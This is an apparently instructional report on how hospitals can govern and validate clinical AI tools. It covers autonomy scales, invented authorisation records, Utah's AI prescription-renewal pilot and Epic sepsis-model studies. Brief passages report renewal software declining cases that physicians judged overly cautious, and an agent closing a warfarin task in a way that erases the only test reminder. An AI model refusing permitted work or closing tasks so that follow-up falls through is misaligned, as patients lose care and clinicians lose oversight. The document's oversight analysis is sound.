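| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Manages potassium for several days, changing tests and doses as results arrive |

Liu and Liu assign a level to a task and an action within a workflow, so one product can have several levels. A sepsis program might display a score (A0), prepare an antibiotic order for signature (A2) and order a blood test by itself (A3). The level can also depend on how a hospital sets up the software, so a vendor that describes its product as "level A2" is describing only one possible configuration. For example, the blood test could have different levels at two hospitals running identical software if only one required a nurse to release it.

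At A2, unlike A1, the software prepares actions that can take effect. A doctor who accepts advice at A1 still has to write the order, and choosing the drug, dose and route gives her another chance to spot a mistake. At A2 the order is already complete, so a wrong dose reaches the patient unless she notices it. Liu and Liu require her approval to be explicit, informed and specific to the case, so a button that signs twenty orders at once would not meet their requirement.

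Clinicians approve each case at A2 (human-confirmed action) but not at A3 (delegated action). At A3 they approve the rule in advance and check results afterwards, so the hospital needs limits that the software cannot exceed, a log of every action and someone with time to read it. An order that takes effect after ten minutes unless a doctor objects is a delegated action, even though it looks like a human-confirmed one, because it goes ahead if nobody reads it.

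### Matching authority to the risk of the task

While the scale describes a tool's existing authority, Pan and colleagues offer a rubric for deciding how much authority it should have, which they call an automation scope of practice. The hospital first divides a workflow into tasks and gives each a provisional tier based on its risk, its urgency, how easily someone can check the output and how much the task depends on a physician's judgement.

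| Tier | What the software may do | Pan and colleagues' examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Provide information or options only | Final diagnosis, chemotherapy dosing, withholding urgent care |
| 1 | Draft or summarise | Clinical notes, summaries of test results |
| 2 | Analyse under supervision | Possible diagnoses, warnings about drug interactions |
| 3 | Act within preset rules | Follow-up scheduling, monitoring reminders, low-risk triage of stable outpatient referrals |

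The hospital then applies four triggers that can require closer review:

- how severe the harm would be if the output were wrong
- whether the action is hard to reverse or leaves little time
- how uncertain the output is, or how far it conflicts with the clinician's view
- whether bias could plausibly distort the decision

A task's tier determines who may act on the tool's output, who supervises, and when a second person must review it. The tier can change from patient to patient. For example, follow-up scheduling is a tier 3 task, but it should move to a more restrictive tier if the patient becomes unstable or important data are missing.

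The two schemes' numbers are easy to confuse, because tier 0 covers the most dangerous tasks while A0 gives software the least authority. A hospital that uses both should write out the names. The schemes are compatible. For example, chemotherapy dosing is in tier 0, where software may offer only information or options, so the hospital would allow A0 or A1 but would not let the software prepare an order.

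The rubric handles time pressure less well. It calls for more human review when a decision is urgent, which is sensible if a hasty action could do harm. But when delay harms the patient, urgency is also the main argument for letting software act. For each action, the committee has to compare the risk of haste with the risk of delay.

Nobody has shown that either scheme improves patients' outcomes. Pan and colleagues based theirs on existing literature, without collecting data or running a formal expert consensus process. Liu and Liu say their worked examples do not establish that delegated action is safe, and they call for independent tests of whether people classify tools consistently, how much work the scheme creates and how it affects care. Jialin Liu and Siru Liu co-wrote both papers, so the similarity between the schemes is not independent support for them. Among other scales, the one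 in *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* also still needs empirical validation. For now, these schemes are useful mainly because a committee using them has to write down what it is allowing a tool to do.

### A triage tool that may raise urgency but not lower it

The following record is for an invented emergency department that sorts patients into five categories of urgency. All its numbers and dates are invented.

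| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tool and task | Triage software, version 4.2, ordering the queue in the adult emergency department |
| Clinical owner | Lead nurse of the department |
| Patients covered | Adults whom a nurse has already triaged and who have a full set of vital signs; excludes pregnant patients and anyone in the resuscitation room |
| Permitted without approval | Raise a patient by one category, once per visit, and tell the nurse in charge why |
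| Permitted only with a nurse's decision | Raise a patient further; lower a patient's category |
| Forbidden | Remove a patient from the queue, order tests, send a patient home, repeat a change that a nurse has reversed |
| Approver | AI committee, with the department's medical director and the chief nurse, 1 February 2027 |
| Evidence | Eight weeks in silent mode (running on live data without showing staff the output), with 9,600 eligible arrivals. The software would have raised 480 patients, and two senior nurses agreed in 312 cases (65%). It would have lowered 600 patients, of whom 18 (3%) went to intensive care within a day |
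| Conditions for suspension | The vital-signs feed fails for 15 minutes; the software raises more than 10% of arrivals in a day; the vendor changes the version; a patient suffers serious harm after a change in the queue. The nurse in charge can also suspend it at any time |
| On suspension | The nurses' categories apply again, but patients already raised keep their place until a nurse reviews them |
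| Review date | 1 August 2027 |

The software may raise a patient by one category without approval (a delegated action), but a clinician must confirm any move to a lower category (a human-confirmed action). For the 70-year-old with vague fatigue, the software recommended moving up two categories. It would raise the patient by one immediately, and the nurse would decide on the second.

If the software had lowered patients' priority by itself, 18 people who soon needed intensive care would have waited longer. A wrong upgrade does less harm to the patient concerned, but it moves them ahead of other sick people. The senior nurses disagreed with 168 upgrades in 56 days, or three a day. The effect on the other people in the queue could not be measured in silent mode because the queue never changed.

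A safety case sets out this reasoning so that others can attack it. Its main claim here would be that one-category upgrades without approval are acceptably safe for the adults covered. That depends on several smaller claims, each with its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Most upgrades are justified | Senior nurses agreed with 65% | A third are not |
| Patients who drop back in the queue come to no harm | None yet | Unknown; a nurse rechecks anyone whom the software's upgrades have moved back twice, and the owner reviews waiting times weekly |
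| Nurses can reverse a change | Test on day and night shifts | A busy nurse may not read the notice |
| The queue survives a failure | Staff switched the software off during a drill | A partial failure may go unnoticed |

The second row is the weakest, and because of it a committee might reasonably approve a four-week trial instead of six months, or it might refuse. Pan and colleagues would let software act alone only on low-risk triage, with clinicians confirming higher-risk cases, and a strict reader would count most emergency arrivals as higher-risk. The hospital answers that a nurse has already assessed everyone and the software can only add urgency. That is a decent answer for the patient who moves up, but it is weaker for the patients who wait longer as a result.

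### An assistant that prepares orders for signature

This second record is also invented, including its numbers.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tool and task | Language-model assistant, version 2.1, drafting orders on two general medical wards |
| Clinical owner | Chief of hospital medicine |
| Patients covered | Adult inpatients with a recorded weight, allergy status and a kidney function result from the past 48 hours |
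| Permitted without approval | Read the chart; draft orders for routine blood tests, plain X-rays and 60 listed medicines, showing the data behind each draft |
| Permitted only with a prescriber's signature | Release an order; the prescriber responsible for that patient signs each one separately |
| Forbidden | Sign or cancel an order; combine patients under one signature; draft orders for chemotherapy, opioids, insulin or anticoagulants |
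| Approver | AI committee, with the director of pharmacy, 1 March 2027 |
| Evidence | Pharmacists reviewed 1,200 test drafts: 1,140 acceptable, 48 with minor faults, 12 potentially harmful (1%). Nine of the 12 had the wrong dose for the patient's kidney function. After the hospital removed medicines that need such adjustment, pharmacists found 2 potentially harmful drafts in another 800 (0.25%) |
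| Conditions for suspension | A prescriber signs a harmful draft and it reaches a patient; the vendor changes the language model; chart data are more than an hour old; pharmacists' corrections double in a week |
| On suspension | Unsigned drafts disappear and prescribers write orders themselves; signed orders stand |
| Review date | 1 June 2027 |

The list of forbidden drugs matters because a clinician can easily approve a mistake that looks plausible. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* recommends explicit permissions, audit logs and defined points for escalation, and warns against adding human oversight as a final check in name only.

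At 400 drafts a day, an error rate of 0.25 per cent would put one potentially harmful draft in front of a prescriber every day, among 399 good ones. The evidence in this record measures the quality of the drafts but doesn't show whether prescribers catch the harmful ones, which they could miss if approval becomes routine. The committee should require a test of how reliably prescribers catch harmful drafts before it extends the assistant to a third ward.

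The condition about the vendor's language model also matters because a new model may make different mistakes, even if it drafts better orders overall. The pharmacists' 2,000 reviews would then apply only to the old version of the tool.

### When permitted actions add up to harm

An agent may work on one patient's care for weeks, and a record that lists permitted actions may not show how they combine. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents*, give the example of a man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner that needs regular blood tests, and is travelling when a test is due. The agent reschedules the test, continues his usual dose, tells him that his last result was in range and closes the task. A protocol might allow each step, but closing the task may delete the only reminder about the test, leaving nobody responsible for it.

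Liu and Liu propose a ledger that keeps the test open, with a deadline and a named owner, until a clinician has reviewed the result. Separate software would check for overdue items, and the agent could not alter its own permissions or the definition of a finished task. If conditions changed, the agent would automatically be limited to making recommendations, or lose its authority entirely, until a clinician renewed it. These proposals are untested too, but the problem they address appears in benchmark results. On PatientAgentBench, which Liu and Liu cite, agents completed 93 to 100 per cent of tasks, while the quality of their triage ranged from 32 to 88 per cent.

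### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah allowed Doctronic, a health technology company, to use AI to renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions, and the state has published unusually full records of the arrangement. The service deals directly with patients at home, but a hospital considering AI for its clinics' renewal requests would face the same choices.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025 for 12 months with one possible extension, allows the software to renew any of 192 listed drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. The software may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. It checks the patient's identity, a photograph of the medicine label and pharmacy dispensing records, then asks about side effects, other medicines and changes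 in health. It sends doubtful cases to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

The software's authority grows in three phases. Physicians review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. Delegation begins with the next 1,000 patients, when physicians review every renewal after it has gone to the pharmacy. After that, they review a monthly sample of 5 to 10 per cent. The agreement lists measures for each phase, including how often physicians agree with the software, but sets no passing threshold for any of them.

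It also matters that everyone reads the terms the same way. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check of 10 per cent of cases, but the agreement calls for a review of every case, which is a much stronger safeguard.

Fierce Healthcare also reports that in the first five months the software recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case, and in 97 per cent of cases at least one of them found the renewal appropriate. The software declined to renew in the other 28 per cent of cases, and physicians called 31 per cent of those decisions overly cautious.

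The 97 per cent agreement rate overstates the software's performance. A second physician reviewed a case only when the first had doubts, so this extra review could raise the rate but not lower it. The physicians also relied on the information the software had gathered, so they would not have seen a recent kidney test that its questions did not cover. They worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review.

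*Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state office's status update, said that after about three months the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. In its own analyses, Doctronic rated the disagreements between its software and the physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. The office also had no robust evidence of benefit, because the pilot leaves most outcome measures to later phases. The pilot was still in phase one in August 2026, so none of these results come from renewals that the software issued on its own.

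The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April to suspend the pilot. The board said that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, and that every renewal requires a clinical reassessment. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that a physician was still reviewing each renewal, that other medical professionals had vetted the plan, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. The board and the state office have since formed a joint working group. A hospital can avoid a similar dispute by involving its pharmacists and physicians in the decision before launch.

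In response to the objections, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed in May removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list. For the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and for clopidogrel, which prevents clots, it proposed requiring current laboratory results, regular physician visits and questions about bleeding before each renewal. A drug list needs the same scrutiny as the software, because the office had said that this list excluded drugs needing routine laboratory monitoring but now wanted blood tests for several drugs on it.

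### Where others have drawn the line

A narrower case in Europe is ChestLink, radiology software that reports a chest X-ray without a radiologist if it finds nothing abnormal and leaves the others to radiologists. Its Lithuanian maker, Oxipit, obtained a CE mark, the approval for sale in the EU, in 2022. Unlike in the triage record, the software removes a human reader instead of adding urgency. As a hypothetical example, if it reported 10,000 X-rays a year alone and missed something important in one in 1,000, ten patients would have a finding that no radiologist had looked for.

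Some US health systems have delegated patient contact to AI agents. The American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026) describes an agent at WellSpan called ANNA, which handles more than 140,000 patient calls a month. It is used only for safety monitoring and reaching patients who are overdue for care. WellSpan says a person reviews every interaction before the system gains more autonomy. At two minutes a call, reviewing them all would take about 4,700 staff hours a month, so it is worth asking whether WellSpan still reviews every call after the early stage of each new use.

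CommonSpirit, another health system, will not let an AI tool diagnose patients without a clinician's involvement. *The AI tools health systems still won't deploy* (Bruce, 2026) describes the uses that technology leaders from Mass General Brigham, Reid Health and elsewhere still rejected in October 2026.

Survey evidence on letting AI act without a clinician's approval is weak. *Hospitals hesitant to adopt fully autonomous AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports a November 2025 survey of health leaders. In it, 62.5 per cent named misinterpretation of data as the top risk of unsupervised AI, 75 per cent relied on human validation, and 12.5 per cent said fully autonomous AI had given them the most value. All three figures are multiples of 12.5, which suggests very few respondents, and a vendor released the survey.

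### The cases for and against more delegation

The strongest reason to let a tool act without approval is that waiting for a clinician can harm patients. Utah's policy office cites an estimate that 22 per cent of the state's adults have no primary care provider, and says a new patient may wait weeks or months for an appointment. It also cites research that associates missed medication with about 125,000 US deaths a year. Doctronic's co-founder attributes about 30 per cent of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription, and easier renewals could help with only part of that.

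*The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) points out that software and people tend to make different errors. Image noise that a radiologist would ignore can mislead software, but software can detect signs of cancer too small for a person to see. The paper proposes that AI act alone on cases that meet set criteria. This would free clinicians for the other cases, provided the hospital can reliably tell the two groups apart.

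The American College of Physicians objects that a refill request can reveal a worsening condition or a complication of the drug, and that agreement between software and physicians does not by itself show that the software is safe to use alone. The second point is right about the Utah figures, because two physicians and a program can all approve a renewal from the same incomplete history.

Much of the dispute is about what to compare the software with. Critics compare it with a physician who knows the patient and checks recent results. Utah's policy office answers that covering clinicians often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, and that pharmacists in most states can issue emergency refills from dispensing history alone. It concedes that a pharmacist or emergency doctor sees the patient in person, and that missing records matter most in chronic disease, which is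 the area the pilot covers. The office chose to encourage access to patients' full records but not require it.

Neither side has measured how often clinicians approve ordinary renewals they should have stopped, and the policy office acknowledges that national data on how carefully clinicians review each request are limited. A hospital could measure its own rate by having pharmacists recheck a few hundred recent renewals against the full chart. If clinicians had wrongly approved one in 200, software that was wrong one time in 100 would do worse, even if it agreed with clinicians 97 per cent of the time. If they had wrongly approved one in 20, keeping the clinician's approval would be hard to justify on safety grounds alone.

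## Testing a tool on the hospital's own patients

An authorisation record needs evidence from the hospital that will use the tool. Local validation provides it by measuring the tool's performance on the hospital's own patients and in its own workflow. In 2024 a third of US hospitals with predictive models did no such testing for most of them. The steps are:

1. Define the outcome the tool should predict and the moment at which a prediction counts.
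2. Test the tool on past records.
3. Run it in silent mode, with the output hidden from the treating clinicians.
4. Check its performance for different groups of patients.
5. Choose the alert threshold.
6. Pilot it with clinicians.
7. Approve it, narrow its use or reject it.

Joyce and colleagues recommend that the team installing the tool record the risks it finds, rate each by severity and likelihood, and submit the results to the governance team.

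### How the first Epic Sepsis Model performed

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, after developing it on 405,000 patient encounters. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

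In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a sepsis model that hundreds of US hospitals had installed by the time the paper was published. They used 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, or 7 per cent. The model's AUC was 0.63.

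At a threshold of 6, the software raised alerts in 6,971 stays, 18 per cent of the total. It flagged 843 of the sepsis cases and missed the other 1,709, so its sensitivity was 33 per cent and its positive predictive value 12 per cent. Only 183 of the flagged sepsis patients had not received antibiotics in time, so an alert might have speeded up treatment in about one of every 38 stays with alerts.

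Epic's definition of sepsis explains much of the gap between its figures and Michigan's. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its model had learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise and when.

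Epic disputed the findings, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had picked a low threshold suited to a rapid response team, that ward doctors and nurses would use a higher one, and that hospitals must tune the model before using it. It added that the model would probably have found 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

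The last point is fair if staff can work through the other alerts. But a higher threshold would have missed even more cases, and it would not have changed the AUC, which covers every threshold. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) also note in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* that Michigan's own hospital operations committee had chosen an alert threshold of 6 from Epic's suggested range of 5 to 8.

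### Why predictions made after treatment look accurate

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2 p.m. and orders blood cultures and antibiotics. At 3 p.m. the software reads the antibiotic order, and the patient's score passes the threshold. At 5 p.m. a blood result completes the formal definition of sepsis. A study that counts every prediction before 5 p.m. records a correct alert two hours in advance, although the doctor acted first, a problem researchers call label leakage.

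Epic's first model used antibiotics as an input, which made leakage likely. Kamran and colleagues measured the effect in 77,582 stays at Michigan by counting predictions up to three different moments:

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first sign of treatment, if that came earlier | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

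In 85 per cent of sepsis cases, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test used to assess sepsis) before the patient met the criteria. When predictions made after those orders were excluded, the model did slightly worse than chance. Some of this fall would probably have happened without leakage, because the record holds less information early in a stay. A lactate order also doesn't prove that the doctor has recognised sepsis. But the first row can't be used to judge whether an alert would give staff new information.

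In *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review), Epic responded that other organisations had studied the same model in clinical use, with different workflows, and had reported benefits for patients.

### Later tests and the second version

The original model also did poorly in Houston, where Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) tested it on 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments (*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*). The median warning time was zero minutes, and half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun.

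Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and hospitals can tune it on their own records. In the four-system study of 2026, Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients. The new version had a higher AUC in all four systems, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. More than 100 health care organisations were still using the original in August 2025, so a hospital should first check which version it has.

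Two health systems in the Boston area tested the second version in silent mode in 2024. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, trained it on Mass General Brigham's own records. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, used the standard, untuned version at Tufts Medicine.

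| Test | Version | Stays or visits | Threshold | Sensitivity | PPV | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (Wong, Otles and colleagues) | 1 | 38,455 | 6 | 33% | 12% | 0.63 |
| Houston (Ostermayer and colleagues) | 1 | 145,885 | 6 | 41% | 31% | no figure |
| Four health systems (Wong and colleagues) | 2, tuned | 227,091 | 14 to 37 | 60% | 13–26% | 0.82–0.92 |
| Mass General Brigham (Dutta and colleagues) | 2, locally trained | 198,494 | 9 | 82% | 11% | 0.89 |
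| Tufts (Tuttle and colleagues) | 2, untuned | 31,951 | 25 | 62% | 15% | 0.86 |

Houston's PPV is the highest in the table only because that row counts alerts at any time, including after sepsis had begun. When the researchers required sepsis to follow within six hours of the alert, PPV fell to 8 per cent and sensitivity to 15 per cent.

The AUC at Tufts depends just as much on the method. For patients who developed sepsis, the researchers used the highest score in the eight hours before it began, and for everyone else the highest score of the whole stay. When they judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

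In two-thirds of the visits at Mass General Brigham, the emergency department sent the patient home. Most of those patients were at very low risk, so they were easy to rank below the sepsis cases. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75 instead of 0.89.

Leakage seems to be a smaller problem in the second version. Under the definition used to train the model, Dutta and colleagues found that the AUC did not fall when they counted only predictions made before staff ordered blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they counted only those made before the first lactate order.

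### Defining the outcome and the moment of prediction

Hospitals can choose from several official definitions of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues applied three to the same visits. Sepsis-3, which researchers use most, requires a suspected infection and signs of organ damage, and it identified 5,832 cases. The federal surveillance definition identified 3,881, and one based on Medicare's quality measure identified 2,366. The researchers reported AUCs of 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94 respectively, and PPVs of 11, 6 and 7 per cent. The hospital should therefore choose its definition before it sees any results, or it may end up choosing the one that makes the tool look best.

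A standard definition can put the start of sepsis too late to be useful. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a study in which 153 clinicians at three medical centres read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. The median alert at Mass General Brigham came 3.4 hours before that point, so by these clinicians' standard it would be more than three hours late. People reading a written case may suspect sepsis sooner than a busy doctor would.

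Ko (2026), in *From principles to practice*, says a hospital should specify a predictive tool's target and prediction horizon (how far ahead it looks), among other things. A usable definition might read: "Among adults on general wards for whom nobody has yet ordered a blood culture, a lactate test or intravenous antibiotics, which patients will meet the Sepsis-3 definition within 12 hours?" This specifies who is in the test, when a prediction counts and the prediction horizon.

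### Past records, then silent mode

A test on past records is quick and exposes no patient to the tool. The main risk is giving the model information before it would have been available. If a nurse took a blood sample at noon and the laboratory released the result at 1 p.m., the model must not have that result at 12:30. The test must also use records that the model was not trained on. Dutta and colleagues trained their version on visits from early 2023 and tested it on visits from 2024. They also checked their automated sepsis labels against 35 patients' charts, which any hospital could do.

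Running the tool in silent mode then shows whether it works on live data, which can have delays, gaps and wrongly mapped fields. At Mass General Brigham, the software stored a score every 15 minutes for five and a half months, and clinicians did not see the scores.

A hospital can properly test a tool on its own patients only before launch. Once staff see alerts, an alert may prompt the blood culture and antibiotics that make a patient count as a sepsis case, so the tool appears more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their 2026 study, which began after the new model went live. They could not run both versions silently because the hospitals already depended on sepsis alerts.

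The silent period should last until the hospital has seen enough cases to measure the tool's sensitivity. If true sensitivity is about 60 per cent, the hospital needs roughly 90 patients with sepsis to measure it to within 10 percentage points either way. The hospital must also decide in advance what to do if someone checking the scores notices an untreated patient who is plainly ill. The safe course is to tell the ward and record that the test influenced that case.

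### Checking subgroups

Tuttle and colleagues found similar accuracy across racial groups and between men and women, but large differences by age. At a threshold of 25, the model flagged 67 per cent of sepsis cases in patients over 69 and only 35 per cent in those under 34. The younger group had just 54 cases, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 24 to 49 per cent, but even 49 per cent is well below the figure for older patients. The model also wrongly flagged about a third of the older patients who did not have sepsis.

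A lower threshold for younger patients would catch more of their cases. The model uses age as an input, so it falls under the federal non-discrimination rule.

A model's accuracy can also vary by department. At Mass General Brigham, the model's AUC for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where nearly everyone is ill and it is harder to distinguish patients who will develop sepsis from those who won't.

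These checks can miss bias in how doctors diagnose sepsis. The Sepsis-3 test used by Wong and colleagues counts patients as septic only if they received cultures and antibiotics. If doctors tend to overlook sepsis in one group, the test counts the overlooked patients as not having sepsis, and a model that misses them too will appear to be right. To look for this bias, a hospital can have clinicians review the charts of patients from that group who deteriorated or died without a sepsis diagnosis.

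### Choosing a threshold that staff can act on

An invented hospital admits 20,000 patients a year, of whom 1,200 have sepsis. Its silent test leaves two possible thresholds:

| | Threshold A | Threshold B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
| Specificity | 80% | 92% |
| Sepsis patients flagged | 960 | 720 |
| Sepsis patients missed | 240 | 480 |
| False alerts | 3,760 | 1,504 |
| All alerts in a year | 4,720 | 2,224 |
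| Alerts a day | about 13 | about 6 |
| PPV | 20% | 32% |

Threshold A triggers false alerts for 20 per cent of the 18,800 patients without sepsis, compared with 8 per cent at threshold B. A also detects 240 more patients with sepsis than B. Choosing A would add 2,496 alerts in total, or about ten for each additional patient with sepsis detected.

Suppose the hospital's response nurses can assess eight patients a day, or 2,920 a year. At threshold B, they can answer nearly all the alerts and reach about 720 patients with sepsis. At threshold A, which is more sensitive, they can answer only 2,920 of the 4,720 alerts, and they reach about 594 patients with sepsis if they take the alerts in no particular order. About 20.3% of A's alerts are for patients with sepsis, so the nurses would have to answer roughly 3,540 alerts a year, or about ten a day, to reach as many of these patients at A as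 at B.

This comparison changes if nurses can see the scores and start with the highest, since they would then leave A's least reliable alerts until last. Some days will also be busier than average. If alerts arrive at random, B will produce more than eight on about one day in six.

The hospital should also check how many of the 240 extra patients needed the alert. If doctors had already begun treating 150 of them when the score passed the threshold, A could help at most 90, or about one for every 28 additional alerts.

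A vendor's suggested threshold can't replace testing on the hospital's own patients. Epic recommended a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation of the second version of its tool, but Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch even 60 per cent of cases.

Many hospitals silence repeat alerts for the same patient, and Wong and colleagues recommend this because it greatly reduces the number of alerts. In a simulation at Tufts, however, silencing repeat alerts for eight hours lowered the AUC for individual predictions from 0.62 to 0.53, because early false alerts suppressed later ones that came closer to the start of sepsis. If nurses watch the patient closely after the first alert, they lose little by not getting a second one.

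### Piloting the tool and deciding

In a pilot, clinicians see the alerts for the first time, usually on a few wards. The hospital can then measure whether clinicians respond, how quickly they do so and what treatment follows. It should set the criteria for success before the pilot starts. For threshold B, the invented hospital might require that nurses answer 90 per cent of alerts within 30 minutes, that sepsis patients receive antibiotics sooner, and that antibiotic use among other patients does not rise.

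A pilot is usually too small to show an effect on deaths. To detect a fall in sepsis mortality from 10 to 8 per cent by the usual statistical standards, the hospital would need about 6,400 sepsis patients, half with the alert and half without it, which is more than five years of its cases.

Randomisation makes a pilot much more informative, and a hospital can do it simply by drawing lots for the order in which wards start using the tool. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, randomised individual patients in Sweden when too few ambulances were available for low-priority calls. Dispatchers saw a computer's risk score for half the patients and followed their normal practice for the rest. The main measure was which patient got the first available ambulance, which the researchers could observe without waiting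 for deaths or complications.

The committee then decides whether to authorise the tool, and its decision can differ between departments. If a sepsis tool passes in the emergency department but fails in intensive care, the committee should authorise it only for the emergency department.

### What trials show about emergency triage

The largest body of results on AI triage comes from a before-and-after study that Taylor and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, 2026) reports the study's main results and an economic analysis. In the study, three emergency departments in one US health system introduced software that predicts a patient's risk of intensive care or death, of emergency surgery, and of admission. The software uses these risks to suggest an urgency level from 1 (most urgent) to 5, with an explanation, and the nurse decides which level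 to assign.

The researchers compared the 180 days before the launch at each site with the 180 days after it, covering about 171,000 visits. The median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes. After adjusting for other changes, they attributed 15.6 minutes of this to the software. The departments also saw 9.6 per cent more patients. But the researchers did not randomise the sites or the patients, and the launches were between 2021 and 2023, when the pandemic was still changing who came to hospital. Some of the researchers also work for the vendor.

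After the launch, nurses placed 35 per cent of patients in the two least urgent levels, up from 24 per cent, which let more patients use fast-track areas. In the invented triage record in the previous section, only a nurse may make this kind of change. A hospital that hopes for the same time savings should count how many downgraded patients later need intensive care.

The financial case depends on an assumption about costs. Levin estimates that the three departments gained $12.6 million if most of their costs were fixed, but only $0.9 million if each extra visit cost as much as an average one. A buyer should ask which assumption a vendor used.

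*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) reports a far larger effect at a public hospital in Istanbul. The study divided 18,000 adults equally among AI-supported triage and two standard methods. The odds of dying in the emergency department were 61 per cent lower with the AI than with the Manchester Triage System, one of the standard methods. This is hard to believe because the study excluded patients with unstable vital signs, yet the narrow margin of error around its result implies several hundred deaths among the 12,000 patients in the AI and Manchester groups. Boğa also says the study could not firmly establish cause and effect.

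A simpler approach reduced waiting time nearly as much as the American software. Researchers from Harvard, Oxford and the Mayo Clinic used machine learning on almost 50,000 past visits to predict which patients would need a bed, then reduced the results to a decision tree that staff can follow without new software. In a 13-week trial with 11,015 patients at Mayo Clinic Arizona, stays fell by 11 minutes, or 4.2 per cent, according to HospiMedica's *Simple Triage Protocol Reduces Emergency Department Length of Stay*. Medical Economics (2026) reports that safety did not suffer. The two studies are not directly comparable, but a committee considering triage software should ask whether a printed decision tree would bring most of the benefit.

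### What trials show about sepsis alerts

Thousands of sepsis models exist, but Dutta and colleagues found few studies showing any clinical effect, and only one suggesting that Epic's model improved outcomes. In that 2023 study by Cull and colleagues, the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44 per cent lower after an alert was introduced.

Dutta and colleagues consider the result highly vulnerable to bias, because the study identified sepsis from billing codes. In a hypothetical example, a hospital records 100 sepsis patients, of whom 15 die. After the launch, staff look harder for sepsis and record 30 more mild cases, all of whom survive. Mortality falls from 15 to 11.5 per cent, and the odds of death by 26 per cent, although the same number of people die. Counting deaths among all patients with a suspected infection would reduce this problem, provided staff don't also start suspecting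 infection more often.

San Diego's estimate of lives saved also came from a before-and-after comparison. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) describes a two-year evaluation of TREWS, a sepsis model from Johns Hopkins, in five hospitals. The researchers collected results during care, whereas most earlier favourable studies used old records. That is an improvement, but without a randomised comparison it is still hard to separate the effect of an alert from the effect of the staff who respond to it quickly.

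Randomised trials are feasible. Yasir Tarabichi of MetroHealth, a co-author of the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, led one in an emergency department and published the results in *Critical Care Medicine* in 2022. The warning went to pharmacists as well as the treating clinicians, and patients received antibiotics sooner. Involving a pharmacist is a modest form of response team because it makes a second person responsible for getting the drug to the patient, so a hospital that copies only the alert should not expect the same result.

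### What a small hospital can do

Small hospitals are short of cases as well as data scientists. Mass General Brigham's test included two critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural. Together they had 102 Sepsis-3 cases in five and a half months, or about nine a month each. At that rate, a hospital would need ten months to measure a tool's sensitivity to within 10 percentage points.

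A much smaller test can still catch a serious failure. Suppose a nurse and a pharmacist review the charts of 20 patients with sepsis and find that the tool flagged six before treatment began. Its estimated sensitivity is 30 per cent, with a plausible range of about 15 to 52 per cent. That range is too wide to distinguish a poor tool from a mediocre one, but it is enough to reject a vendor's claim of 80 per cent. The same two people can review every alert from a month in silent mode and use a spreadsheet to calculate the PPV and daily workload.

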